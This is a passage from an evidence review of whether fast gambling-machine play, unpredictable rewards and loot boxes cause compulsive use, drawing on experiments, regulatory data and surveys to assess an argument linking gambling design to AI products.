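Faster play might weaken self-control in ways that don't show up in how much time or money people spend in a short session. Harris and colleagues tested this by building a second task into their slot machine. Players pressed a key to spin when an on-screen button was green, and had to hold back when it was red. The button was green for all of the first 30 spins, so that pressing became a habit. In the next 60 spins, it was red one time in five.

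Players correctly held back from pressing 86.7% of red buttons when bets were 4.5 seconds apart, 75.5% at three seconds and 65.8% at 1.5 seconds. Each session had 12 red buttons, so players made between one and two mistakes at the slowest speed and about four at the fastest. Everyone played 90 spins at every speed, so the result can't be due to the fast machine offering more chances to bet. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that speed affects people in ways other than increasing the number of bets they make.

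The effect of speed is less clear. Players reacted faster on the fast machine, averaging 0.61 seconds compared with 0.84 on the slow one, and people make more mistakes at most tasks when they hurry. Failing to stop a key press in time is also very different from failing to stop gambling and go home. Players rated their self-control at just under 7 out of 9 at all three speeds, which could mean that they were unaware of losing control or that they were thinking of something more important than a key press.

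Two further conditions tested whether it is better to lengthen the spin or to lock the machine after it. In both, the reels spun for 1.5 seconds, followed by a pause that brought the total to 3 or 4.5 seconds. At 3 seconds, the pause made no reliable difference (80.5% correct, compared with 75.5% for the longer spin). At 4.5 seconds, the pause was worse (74.5% correct, compared with 86.7%). Both 4.5-second versions allow the same number of bets an hour, so betting speed cannot explain the difference. Players were more aroused in the version with a pause and enjoyed it less, perhaps because they were impatient for the next spin.

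Pauses did better when Corr and Thompson gave 42 people a computer card game in which carrying on eventually stopped paying. Those who had to wait five seconds after each result played about 40 cards on average, and the others played 66. The same researchers also found that people played fewer cards after a pause in an experiment that included 42 problem gamblers, probably the group that interests regulators most. But Harris and Griffiths observe that it isn't clear whether the pause gave people time to think or just made the game less fun.

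Harris and colleagues found that players reported more trance-like experiences, such as losing track of time, at the slowest speed than at the fastest, contrary to the popular theory that rapid play puts gamblers into a kind of trance. On a scale from 5 to 25, players averaged 9.8 at the slowest speed and 6.5 at the fastest. All of these scores are low, and players' minds may have wandered on the slow machine because it was boring. A trance might also be unlikely in 90-spin sessions with people who have no gambling problem.

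Some evidence suggests that speed leads certain people to take bigger risks. In the Norwegian experiment, students who had reported some gambling problems placed larger bets than the others when results came after 0.4 seconds, but not at the two slower speeds. Every student had to play 100 spins, so the difference can't be explained by faster games allowing more bets. The researchers also reported a statistical interaction between speed and risk. However, only 27 students had reported such problems, about nine at each speed. Harris and Griffiths call these students problem gamblers, but Mentzoni and colleagues had excluded the three students who scored high enough for that label.

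Fast play may also make it harder for gamblers to keep track of how much they have played and spent. The faster group in Quebec underestimated how many games they had played, and the men in Worhunsky and Rogers' experiment underestimated their spending most on the fastest machine. They had more games to remember, so this too could partly result from playing more games. Siemens and Kopp avoided that problem by having 150 American students make the same number of bets with either a short or a long delay between them. Wheaton and colleagues report that students with the longer delay had a more accurate idea of their balance during play, though not at the end.

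### What happened when Britain slowed its online slots

Harris and Griffiths suggest that speed may affect people gradually, over longer than one experimental session. Data from real gambling sites could show such an effect. Britain's 2.5-second minimum for online slots took effect in October 2021, along with several other design changes. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) used data from a sample of operators to compare the six months before the changes with the six months after.

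The share of sessions that lasted more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. But the total number of sessions rose by a fifth, from 32.6 million a month to 39.2 million, so the number of long sessions increased by about 6%. The share of accounts that lost more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, while the share that lost more than £50 was almost unchanged, at 26.7% before and 26.6% after. The share of spins with stakes above £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, and the number with stakes above £100 fell by over half.

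The Gambling Commission concluded that the changes had reduced the intensity of play and that gamblers had not raised their stakes to compensate. The second conclusion is better supported, because stakes fell. The first is less certain, because the smaller share of long sessions could mean that people stopped sooner, that they split their gambling into more visits, or that new customers played briefly. The figures count sessions rather than people, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

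The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of speed, because the new rules banned autoplay and the celebration of losses as wins, among other features, and there was no comparison group of operators who had kept the old designs. The Gambling Commission acknowledges several other complications. Many companies had already made some of the changes voluntarily, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Some introduced their own maximum stakes, which probably did more than the rules to reduce very large bets. Covid restrictions were also changing, and many customers had never played faster than 2.5 seconds a spin. The comparison is also between a summer and a winter, and people may gamble differently in different seasons.

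The measure closest to compulsive use was whether gamblers stayed within the time they had meant to play, which did not change significantly. The data came from surveys that asked people to recall the past 12 months, so they might well have missed a modest improvement. The Commission could not assess whether problem gambling fell, because the health survey it would have relied on had changed its method.

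*Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines* (Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner, 2024) reports an experiment at a Swedish online casino, with the comparison group that the British assessment lacked. The operator, ATG, added autoplay to 40 slot machines and left 40 similar ones unchanged. Autoplay places a series of bets without further button presses. Swedish law required three seconds between autoplay spins, so the feature did not raise the maximum speed, but it could keep people at a steady pace and save them the effort of choosing each bet.

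The amount bet on the machines with autoplay was 7–9% higher than the researchers would have expected without it. The number of spins may have risen by 2–3%, but that result depended on the statistical assumptions. Net losses showed no clear change, but they vary so much by luck that the data were compatible with anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise of more than 20%. Because the same customers could use both sets of machines, some of the increase may have come from people switching to the ones with autoplay. The data were daily totals for each set of machines, so they can't show whether the extra bets came from people with gambling problems.

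## Whether fast games cause gambling problems or attract people who have them

The experiments on speed lasted minutes or a few hours, too short for anyone to develop a gambling disorder. The British regulator couldn't tell whether problem gambling fell after online slots slowed down. The evidence on disorder comes instead from surveys, studies that follow gamblers over time, and countries that have removed gambling machines.

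*A meta-analysis of problem gambling risk factors in the general adult population* (Allami, Hodgins and colleagues, 2021) pooled 104 surveys and ranked 57 factors by the strength of their association with gambling problems. Internet gambling had the highest odds ratio, at 7.59, followed by 7.20 for slot machines outside casinos, while weekly lotteries had an odds ratio of only 1.36. Being male and being under 30 were each associated with roughly double the odds, a much weaker association than for internet gambling or slot machines.

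### What the odds ratios show

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a typical survey, about 3% of people who did not gamble online had a gambling problem, so their odds were 3 to 97. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 7.59 gives internet gamblers a 19% chance of having a problem. Their risk is therefore about 6.3 times as high, a little less than the odds ratio. Allami and colleagues defined a gambling problem broadly, as a score of 3 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) or the equivalent on another questionnaire.

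An odds ratio can't show whether internet gambling causes problems or people with problems go online to gamble, because it is the same whichever way it is calculated. If, for example, 190 of 1,000 internet gamblers have a gambling problem, compared with 30 of 1,000 other people, the odds of having a problem are 190/810 in the first group and 30/970 in the second, a ratio of about 7.6. The odds of gambling online are 190/30 among the 220 people with a problem and 810/970 among the 1,780 without one, which is again a ratio of about 7.6.

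*The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) estimated the share of each game's adult players who had a gambling problem. The share was highest for online casino games and slots, at 15.8% (margin of error 10.7% to 21.6%), compared with 2.0% for lotteries and raffles. These percentages describe people who were playing at the time of the surveys, so they don't show how many people who try an online slot will develop a problem.

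Neither set of figures is closely related to how fast the games are. In the first, daily lotteries had an odds ratio of 4.69, almost the same as casino table games and well above scratchcards (2.68), although a scratchcard buyer can play again within seconds. In the second, gambling machines and sports betting both had rates between 8% and 9%.

### Who plays the fast games

Someone who already has a gambling problem might turn to slot machines because they offer the quickest chance of winning back losses. Worhunsky and Rogers found no sign that problem gamblers prefer faster slot machines, but the machines they compared differed by only a few seconds, so the finding may not apply to the choice between a slot machine and a lottery ticket.

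People with gambling problems take part in more types of gambling, so they are among the players of almost every game. In *Are There Riskier Types of Gambling?*, Gooding and Williams (2023) analysed a survey of 10,199 Canadians, nearly all of whom gambled at least once a month. Those with a gambling problem regularly took part in 3.2 types of gambling on average, compared with 1.8 for the whole sample.

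If problem gamblers play more types of games than other people do, an unpopular game can look dangerous even when it causes no problems. Suppose that 100 problem gamblers play both bingo and the lottery, while 800 other people play only the lottery and 100 others play only bingo. Then 11% of lottery players and 50% of bingo players have a problem, even if neither game caused any of them. In the Canadian survey, less popular types of gambling tended to have a larger share of players with a problem (the correlation between popularity and that share was −0.88).

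Players of different games also differ in age and in where they live. In the Gambling Commission's data, 17% of people who gambled every week on something other than lottery draws scored 8 or more on the PGSI, compared with 1% of those who played only lottery draws every week. But 30% of the first group were under 35, compared with 8% of the second, and the first group was much more likely to live in a deprived area.

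Fast games may also be easier to reach. Slot machines in casinos had an odds ratio of 3.61 in the pooled surveys, half the figure for slot machines elsewhere, though only four surveys reported the casino figure. The difference suggests that it matters whether people come across a machine in a bar or have to travel to it. *Nudging Online Gamblers to Withdraw Money* cites a survey of 2,631 American adults in which those who lived within 10 miles of a casino were more likely to have gambling problems. Slot machines also have features besides speed that could do harm. *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* lists banknote slots and bets on several lines at once alongside rapid play.

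Marketing is another difference. James, Kim and colleagues point out in *Causal inference methods in gambling research* (2023) that gambling advertisements target younger men, who may be more vulnerable to addiction whichever games they play.

### Comparing similar gamblers

A year after the Canadian survey, 4,707 of the participants answered it again. Gooding and Williams calculated how well each type of gambling in the first year predicted a gambling problem in the second, before and after adjusting for the number of types each person played.

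| Type of gambling, at least monthly | Players with a problem in the first year | Odds ratio for a problem in the second year | Odds ratio after allowing for number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling machines | 44.0% | 1.92 | 1.39 |
| Casino table games | 60.6% | 1.80 | 1.19 |
| Scratchcards and other instant games | 21.3% | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| Bingo | 48.6% | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Sports betting | 41.8% | 1.31 | 0.94 |
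| Online gambling | 32.7% | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Lotteries and raffles | 12.1% | 0.65 | 0.27 |

These ratios compare regular gamblers with other regular gamblers, so they aren't comparable with the 7.59 from the general population.

The number of types of gambling people took part in predicted problems better than any single type did. Once the analysis controlled for that number, bingo and sports betting no longer predicted problems, but gambling machines still did. The odds ratio for machines was 1.32 after further adjustment for how often people gambled and how much time and money they spent. Among people who played only one type of game, problems were also more common for machine players than for buyers of lottery or instant tickets, and the number of types cannot explain that difference.

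The odds ratio for instant games fell below 1, which is hard to reconcile with the view that speed is what matters. A survey in Massachusetts had a similar result. *The importance of friends and family to recreational gambling* reports that instant tickets strongly predicted at-risk gambling until the analysis included the number of types of gambling people took part in, whereas casino gambling still predicted it afterwards.

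These adjustments could hide some of the harm slot machines do. If the machines get people interested in other kinds of gambling, or lead them to spend more, then the extra games and spending are part of how the machines cause harm. The adjustments also don't cover traits such as impulsiveness, so some of the remaining link between slot machines and gambling problems could come from the traits of the people who play them.

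A more serious limitation is that the one-year analysis included people who already had a gambling problem in the first year. If they kept both the problem and their usual games, the games would appear to predict the problem. *What's the Harm?*, a master's thesis by Gooding (2023), describes a second analysis of the same survey that left these people out when predicting new problems. Gooding and colleagues settled on five predictors, none of which was a particular game. The five included the number of types of gambling people played and their largest loss in a single day.

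Earlier Canadian research comes closer to showing that playing machines precedes gambling problems. According to *The Gambling Consumption Mediation Model (GCMM)*, people who played machines or casino games at least once a month were more likely to move from low-risk to high-risk gambling. Three other long-term studies that Gooding and Williams review also found that playing particular games predicted problems a year later. These games included gambling machines in Ontario and Alberta, but in Massachusetts, where machines were scarce, they included traditional lotteries, which are slow.

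James and colleagues used nine British surveys from 2007 to 2018 to compare players of each game with similar people who did not play it. One of their methods, propensity score matching, estimates how likely each person is to play slot machines, given their age, sex, income, education, health, and smoking and drinking habits. It pairs each player with a non-player who was about as likely to play. Another method groups people into broad categories, such as age bands, and compares only those in the same categories.

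In the 2007 survey, people who played slot machines scored 0.82 points higher on the PGSI, on average, than people who didn't. The first method reduced the gap to 0.53 points and the second to 0.48. For lotteries, the gap was 0.23 points before matching and about 0.16 after. Across all nine surveys, the associations were largest for online gambling and slot machines and smallest for lotteries.

So differences in age, income and health explain only part of the association. But James and colleagues did not match people on the other games they played, so the gap for slot machines may partly reflect those games. They also kept non-gamblers, about a third of the 2007 sample, in the analysis and gave them a score of zero. A slot player's match might therefore be someone who doesn't gamble, and comparing the two shows little about whether slots are worse than other games. James and colleagues accept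 that some games may be more addictive or may just appeal more to people at risk.

### What happened when the machines disappeared

If slot machines only attract people who would have gambling problems anyway, removing the machines should send those people to other games and leave gambling problems about as common. Norway provides a test. In 2001 it had about 19,000 slot machines, many in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. The government banned them from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed them a year later.

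Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, used surveys of about 2,000 Norwegians a year. In 2005–2007, an average of 18.7% had played slot machines in the past year. In 2008–2013, the average was 1.5%, even though the state operator introduced replacement machines from 2009, which were far fewer and required a player card that enforced a limit on losses. The share gambling on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

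Gambling problems also fell. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell nearly 70%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, while the gambling industry's revenue fell by a third. The share of Norwegians who scored 3 or more on the PGSI fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.6% in 2008, rose to 4.4% in 2010, and fell to 3.0% in 2013. The surveys used different methods, so some of these changes may not be real.

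Another study, *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), followed 1,293 machine players through the ban. They gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems after the machines had gone. Some improvement is likely in any group of heavy gamblers, even without a ban, because people who are at their worst when a study begins tend to get better. Engebø and colleagues also cite research in which only half of the frequent slot players cut down.

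The Norwegian evidence has no comparison group, and overall gambling participation was also falling in Sweden and Denmark. But the fall in Norway was steepest just as the gambling machines were disappearing, and the drop in helpline calls was very large. Both are hard to explain if the machines only attracted people who already had gambling problems.

Some people still needed help with other games. Science Norway reports that slot players fell from a majority to a third of the gamblers seeking treatment. This is a share, so it doesn't show how many people developed problems with other games.

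The earlier ban on banknotes suggests that speed was not the machines' only harmful feature. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes surveys of about 60,000 adolescents, in which the share with gambling problems fell by 20% after the ban. The reels could still spin as fast as before, although players had to keep feeding in coins.

Finland had the comparison group that Norway lacked. During the second wave of Covid, from November 2020 to May 2021, gambling machines stayed open in one hospital district, North Savo, and closed for a time in all the others. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) compares North Savo with neighbouring Central Finland. The closures reduced the total amount staked in Central Finland by about 40%, and online gambling did not increase significantly. When the machines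 reopened, gambling returned to the same trend as in North Savo, so several months without machines had no lasting effect.

Buri and colleagues also studied individual shops and bars that lost their machines in 2022 and 2023. Affected players reduced their total stakes by 5.9%. About two-thirds of the money they would have put into the missing machines went into other machines. The heaviest gamblers moved some of their money to other types of game, but they too staked less in total.

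The Finnish data cover only the state monopoly, and about half of online gambling takes place on foreign sites. They also measure stakes, not gambling problems. In both countries, the closures removed every feature of the machines at once, including their lights, sounds and place beside the supermarket till. The closures are evidence that machines cause gambling, and in Norway probably gambling problems, but they can't show how much of this is due to speed.

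### How well supported each claim is

The claim that speed raises spending has moderate support. Slowing online roulette reduced betting slightly, but slowing machines in Australian clubs and hotels made no clear difference.

The claim that speed makes it harder to stop has weaker support. It rests mainly on the key-press experiment and the small Danish study of pathological gamblers, and most of the experiments that measured playing time found no clear difference.

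The claim that speed causes gambling disorder is plausible but unproven. Gambling machines probably cause some gambling problems, because the association remains after adjusting for other gambling and because problems fell when Norway removed the machines. Speed may well be one of the reasons, but no study has isolated its effect, and the results for scratchcards and daily lotteries suggest that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a strong association. *Risk factors for gambling and harmful gambling*, a British government review of 39 earlier reviews, found that most of the underlying studies had surveyed people only once, and more surveys of that kind are unlikely to settle the question.

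A better test would randomly assign online customers to faster or slower versions of the same games, follow them for a year or more, and count how many develop gambling problems. The argument from gambling to AI starts from the premise that fast loops help cause compulsive gambling, which is only a reasonable hypothesis without such a test.

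## Unpredictable rewards and why frequency may strengthen them

Someone who presses a slot machine's button usually wins nothing and can't predict which press will pay. The psychologist B. F. Skinner analysed slot machines in 1953 in terms of this unpredictable pattern of reward, and many researchers since have thought that the pattern helps to keep gamblers playing. The pattern might also explain why pace matters, because a faster machine delivers more surprises an hour. If it has this effect whatever the prize, money may not be essential, which is what the second premise of the argument from gambling to AI requires.

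### Schedules of reward

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which actions earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement, every action earns one. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, as with a café card that makes every fourth coffee free. Under a variable-ratio schedule, the number of actions needed varies unpredictably around an average.

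| Schedule | Twelve presses (● reward, ○ nothing) | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | ●●●●●●●●●●●● | 12 |
| Fixed-ratio, every fourth press | ○○○●○○○●○○○● | 3 |
| Variable-ratio, every fourth press on average | ○●○○○○○●○○○● | 3 |

Slot machines use a version called a random-ratio schedule, in which every spin has the same chance of winning whatever happened before. A losing run therefore has no maximum length, whereas experimenters who use variable-ratio schedules usually set one. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reports that a mechanical three-reel machine pays out on about 9% of spins. At that rate, a player has about a one in ten chance of losing all of the next 25 spins, which would take about a minute at one spin every 2.5 seconds.

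Two players on the same machine can have very different experiences. John Haw, an Australian psychologist, suggests that early wins and the number of losing spins matter more to gamblers' behaviour than the average frequency of wins.

People and animals that were rewarded only some of the time tend to keep going for longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation is that those rewarded only some of the time take longer to notice that the rewards have stopped. If a machine has paid on every press, a player can notice the change after a single loss, but a player used to runs of 25 losses can't easily tell a machine that has stopped paying from ordinary bad luck.

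James and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 122 people at the University of Nottingham. On each round of a simulated slot machine, participants chose whether to bet 3p or skip. Some won 70% of their bets and others 30%, with an average prize of 20p. Once they had accumulated £10, the machine stopped paying out without warning and ran for another 50 rounds. The statistical model implies that a typical participant from the 70% groups bet on six to eight of those rounds, compared with 19 to 26 for the 30% groups.

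That experiment varied how often people won but not how predictable their wins were. Comparisons of predictable and unpredictable schedules have had mixed results. James and colleagues cite an animal experiment that found no difference between fixed, variable and random ratios. They also cite later research that found more persistence under random than fixed ratios, particularly when rewards were very rare. Rarity may therefore explain some of the persistence attributed to unpredictability.

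### Prediction error

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward someone receives and the reward they expected:

δ = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the player has learned the true odds. The expected reward then equals the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning | Reward expected | δ after a win | δ after a loss | Average size of δ, ignoring its sign |
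|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.18 |

A rare win is the biggest single surprise, but an even chance produces the most surprise per spin.

Some brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation, behave as if they were signalling the prediction error, δ. In recordings from monkeys, these cells fired in a burst when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a picture reliably came before the juice, the cells responded to the picture and no longer to the juice. If the expected juice failed to arrive, they briefly fired less.

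Addictive drugs may bypass this process by raising dopamine directly, so the brain registers a positive error every time, even when the user fully expects the drug. Zack, St. George and Clark (2020) argue in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* that gambling can have a similar effect because wins are unpredictable, so each one remains a surprise.

But the comparison with drugs has a weakness. A drug that produces a positive prediction error on every use can keep raising the value the user's brain attaches to it, whereas a gambler's positive and negative errors cancel out on average once expectations match the odds. For example, if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and the chance of winning is 10%, the average error is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Surprising wins alone therefore can't explain why gambling would escalate.

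Zack and colleagues propose several further effects. Dopamine may rise while the player waits for the outcome, which could be rewarding in itself. Repeated uncertainty may make the dopamine system more reactive over time (sensitisation), and the stress of expected wins that don't arrive may add to this sensitisation. High background levels of dopamine may also make losses register less strongly.

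### Dopamine before the outcome

The idea that dopamine rises during the wait comes from an experiment on monkeys by Fiorillo and colleagues, published in 2003. Each picture the monkeys saw signalled a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of juice. When the outcome was uncertain, the dopamine cells fired faster and faster between the picture and the moment the juice was due. This activity was strongest at 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest.

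The finding does not show that a 50% chance of reward is the most addictive. The monkeys were not gambling, and the experiment did not test for addiction. They licked the juice spout more as the probability of juice rose, so they did not lick most at 50%, despite the extra dopamine activity. A slot machine's odds may also be far from 50%. Zack and colleagues say that players on commercial machines win and lose about equally often, but the win rate on mechanical machines was 9%. Part of the gap may exist because modern machines often present a payout smaller than the stake as a win.

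Later experiments also raised doubts about what the rising activity means. In rats running through a maze, dopamine rose as they approached the food, even after they had learned the task. This suggested that the signal tracked how close the reward was rather than how uncertain it was. But a further study with the same maze found a component of the dopamine signal that increased with uncertainty.

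In people, the most relevant evidence is Zald and colleagues' brain-imaging study of healthy volunteers, who won on every fourth turn in one condition and equally often but unpredictably in the other. Dopamine release was significantly above baseline only in the unpredictable condition. As with the Danish slot machines, this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two conditions. In another study, researchers told patients with Parkinson's disease that they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving their medication. A placebo reliably released dopamine only in the 75% group.

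Clark acknowledges that the theory is hard to test because dopamine is difficult to measure in humans, especially its slow background activity.

### Layers, timing and frequency

Zack and colleagues point out that a game can be uncertain in several ways. A player may not know whether a reward will come, how large it will be, when it will arrive, or which of many versions it will be. A slot machine combines the first two. A video game that gives out random items can add the last, and an unlimited supply of new items could keep surprising players. In the monkey experiment, dopamine activity before the outcome was greatest when the amount of juice also varied.

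The theory also depends on how soon people find out the result. Shen and colleagues offered people rewards for repeating tasks such as running laps of a track. Some received five points for each round, while others received either three or five. People were more likely to repeat the task for the uncertain reward, even though it was worth less on average. This happened only when they learned the result immediately after each round. If the same is true of gambling, the time between a bet and its outcome matters separately from the number of bets an hour.

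Frequency then multiplies the surprises:

Surprise per hour = average size of δ × events per hour

A slot machine that pays on 10% of spins and spins 1,440 times an hour produces about 260 units of surprise an hour, counting each win as worth 1. Bets on red at a roulette wheel that spins once a minute produce about 30. Each roulette spin is more surprising on average because the odds are closer to even, but the slot machine produces more surprise per hour because it spins 24 times as often.

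A faster game delivers more surprises per hour, but if a thousand surprises have the same effect whether they take an hour or a month, speed only makes that effect arrive sooner. Zack and colleagues suggest that concentrating wins and losses in a short session may itself increase sensitisation. They compare it to intermittent doses of stimulant drugs, which sensitise animals particularly strongly. But intermittent doses have gaps between them, so the comparison doesn't clearly imply that the fastest game would sensitise players most.

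Some research on learning suggests the opposite, since animals often learn an association better when the trials are further apart. The Nottingham experiment, which also varied the pause after each round between three and ten seconds, had a similar result among people who had won 30% of the time. For them, the model implies about 19 bets in the last 50 rounds with the short pause and 26 with the long one. Among those who had won 70% of the time, the figures were 8 and 6.

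The people who stayed in the group with rare wins and long pauses may have been unusually patient. The researchers replaced 18 participants who dropped out, about 15 of them from that group. They also excluded three people who stopped betting almost as soon as the machine stopped paying. With about 30 people in each group, including those three would reduce the 26 to roughly 23. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that slower games make people persist, but it does not support the idea that faster games do.

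### From gamblers to people who scroll

Two of the three researchers have since extended the theory to video games, online shopping, social media and pornography. They argue that endless scrolling and personalised recommendations are new sources of variable reward. Someone scrolling doesn't know whether the next item will be dull or enjoyable, and finds out within a second or two. Because there is always another item, they can repeat this hundreds of times in an evening.

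The steps in this argument rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards increase reward-seeking and risk-taking | Experiments on rats |
| Dopamine rises while a reward is uncertain | Recordings from monkeys and rats; scans of healthy people |
| Learning the result at once makes uncertain rewards more motivating | Experiments on healthy people |
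| The dopamine system is more reactive in gambling disorder | Scans of people who already had the disorder |
| Packing surprises closer together strengthens their effect | Analogy with drug doses |
| Feeds and recommendations affect people in the same way | Mostly argument |

The rat experiments are the strongest evidence that unpredictability itself changes behaviour. In one, researchers randomly assigned rats to predictable or unpredictable food rewards. Those given unpredictable rewards became increasingly drawn to the lever that signalled food, first approaching it, then sniffing it and eventually biting it. In another, rats that had received a sweet solution on a variable-ratio schedule later made riskier choices than rats trained on a fixed ratio.

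The evidence from gamblers is harder to interpret. After taking amphetamine, people with gambling disorder released more dopamine than healthy volunteers did. Years of uncertain rewards may have sensitised them, or the difference may have existed before they started gambling. Zack and colleagues accept that their case rests largely on indirect evidence.

*Citizens Versus the Internet* describes an analysis of four large social media datasets in which people timed their posts according to the social rewards they received, much as models of animal learning predict. But people learn from rewards in most of what they do, so this isn't a sign of addiction. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and Gunschera et al. (2026) report results that challenge the idea that problematic social media use resembles established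 addictions in the brain.

Personalisation could even reduce uncertainty. Suppose a viewer enjoys half the clips in a feed, and better recommendations raise the share to 90%. The average size of δ then falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If the viewer now stays longer, better clips are a likelier explanation than less predictable ones. The clips could still surprise the viewer in other ways, such as being funny for different reasons, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

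### Whether money is essential

Gamblers say that winning money is one of their main reasons for gambling. Tabri, Xuereb and colleagues, in *Associations between financial gambling motives, gambling frequency, and level of problem gambling*, pooled 44 studies of financial motives for gambling. The strength of these motives had a correlation of 0.35 with the severity of gambling problems, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in severity. Adjusting for other motives, such as excitement and escape, roughly halved the association, to a standardised coefficient of 0.18.

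Money therefore seems to matter, but it is unclear whether financial motives lead to gambling problems or result from them. Someone with gambling debts has a new reason to want a large win. The studies in the analysis were all cross-sectional, meaning they measured motives and problems at the same time. Tabri and colleagues cite a rare study that followed gamblers over time, in which financial motives did not predict later problems after adjusting for other motives.

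These results can't show whether the premise is true, because the people in the studies were gamblers. Even those with weak financial motives could lose money on the games they played. A better test would use the same pattern of rewards with no money involved.

### Loot boxes

Loot boxes come closest to such a test among products that researchers have studied in detail. A loot box is a virtual container in a video game that gives the player a random item, such as a weapon or a costume. Players can often buy boxes with real money, so loot boxes usually keep the stake found in gambling and remove only the cash prize.

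*Loot boxes, problem gambling, and problem video gaming*, a review of surveys, found that people who bought more loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. The average correlation was 0.27, and 12 of 13 publications reported a positive association. The association was weakest for free boxes and stronger where players sold the items they received, which suggests that money affects its strength.

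Adults who already gamble show a similar pattern. *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,709 Canadians who gambled at least monthly and played video games. More than half of those who bought loot boxes had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems, compared with about a fifth of those who did not. The association remained after adjusting for other gambling, but people with gambling problems may be more attracted to loot boxes.

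Studies that follow people over time can help separate these explanations. In *The gamblers of the future*, Brooks and Clark surveyed young adults twice, six months apart. Among those who did not gamble at first, people who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the second survey. Spending on items that players could choose directly did not predict who started gambling. The comparison is useful because both kinds of purchase cost money, but only loot boxes are random.

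A much smaller replication study in British Columbia, *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025), began with 83 people who said they did not currently gamble, of whom 54 completed the second survey. Loot box spending predicted who started gambling, but the analysis used the earlier study's results as its starting point, so the finding is not fully independent of that study. Some of the apparent new gamblers may also have been returning to gambling, since 35 of the 83 had gambled before.

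Researchers followed 561 adolescents in Belgium for a year. *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* reports that those who had used features such as loot boxes and prize wheels were more likely to gamble later, but gambling did not predict later use of these features. The effects were modest, and most of the 2,289 adolescents in the first survey were not in the final sample. Studies of adults are less consistent. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* counts four that tested whether gaming leads to gambling, two of which found an effect.

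Even if loot boxes lead people to gamble, this would not show that people use loot boxes compulsively, which is the more relevant question for an AI product. The studies also focused on spending and participation, not on how quickly players opened successive boxes, so they provide little evidence about event frequency.

### Unpredictable rewards in everyday life

Anglers, scientists and people checking their email all seek unpredictable rewards, and most come to no harm. If unpredictable rewards were enough to cause addiction, these activities should be much more dangerous than they are.

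Activities with unpredictable rewards differ in how quickly those rewards can come. A scientist may wait months for a result, and an angler may wait an hour for a bite. Checking email more often doesn't make more messages arrive, so someone who looks every minute gets the same messages as someone who looks every hour, with many more disappointments. By contrast, each spin of a slot machine or swipe of a feed produces a new outcome, so a person who acts faster gets more rewards.

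Fast, unpredictable rewards also have to matter to the person. Someone tossing a coin for fun gets an uncertain result every few seconds, at the odds that produced the most dopamine activity in monkeys, but soon gets bored. Zack and colleagues make a related point about need, noting that a signal for food attracts a hungry animal more than one that has just eaten. Similarly, a large win may appeal more to a gambler in debt. A lonely person might also value a friendly message more than someone with company does, but that is an extrapolation from the theory.

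A majority of frequent gamblers report no problems, so an activity can be dangerous for a few people even if it is harmless for most. Finding variable rewards in a product therefore doesn't show that the product harms anyone. James and Tunney (2016), in *The need for a behavioural analysis of behavioural addictions*, criticise researchers for measuring supposed addictions without first asking what makes the behaviour addictive. The literature they discuss includes proposed addictions to tango dancing and fortune telling.

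James and Tunney also note that unpredictable rewards aren't necessary for addiction, because drugs mostly reward the user every time. Some video games linked to addiction, such as StarCraft in South Korea, don't use gambling-like schedules either. A product that rewards users almost every time, as an AI companion might, could therefore still lead to compulsive use, but the slot machine would be the wrong model for that use.

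## Feedback that makes losses look like wins

A slot machine's design, as well as its odds, affects how often players think they have won. Many modern machines play winning sounds after spins that lost money, and many show losing combinations that look almost like a jackpot. A fast machine is ready for the next bet before the player has had much time to work out what the last one cost.

### Losing five cents to a fanfare

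An old three-reel machine has one payline, the row where symbols must match. A multiline machine takes bets on many lines at once, most of them zigzags across the screen. If a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines and only one line pays, returning 15 cents, the player loses five cents. The machine still highlights the matching symbols, plays a tune and counts up a "win" of 15 cents. This is a loss disguised as a win, an outcome that returns less than the stake but comes with the sounds or images of a win.

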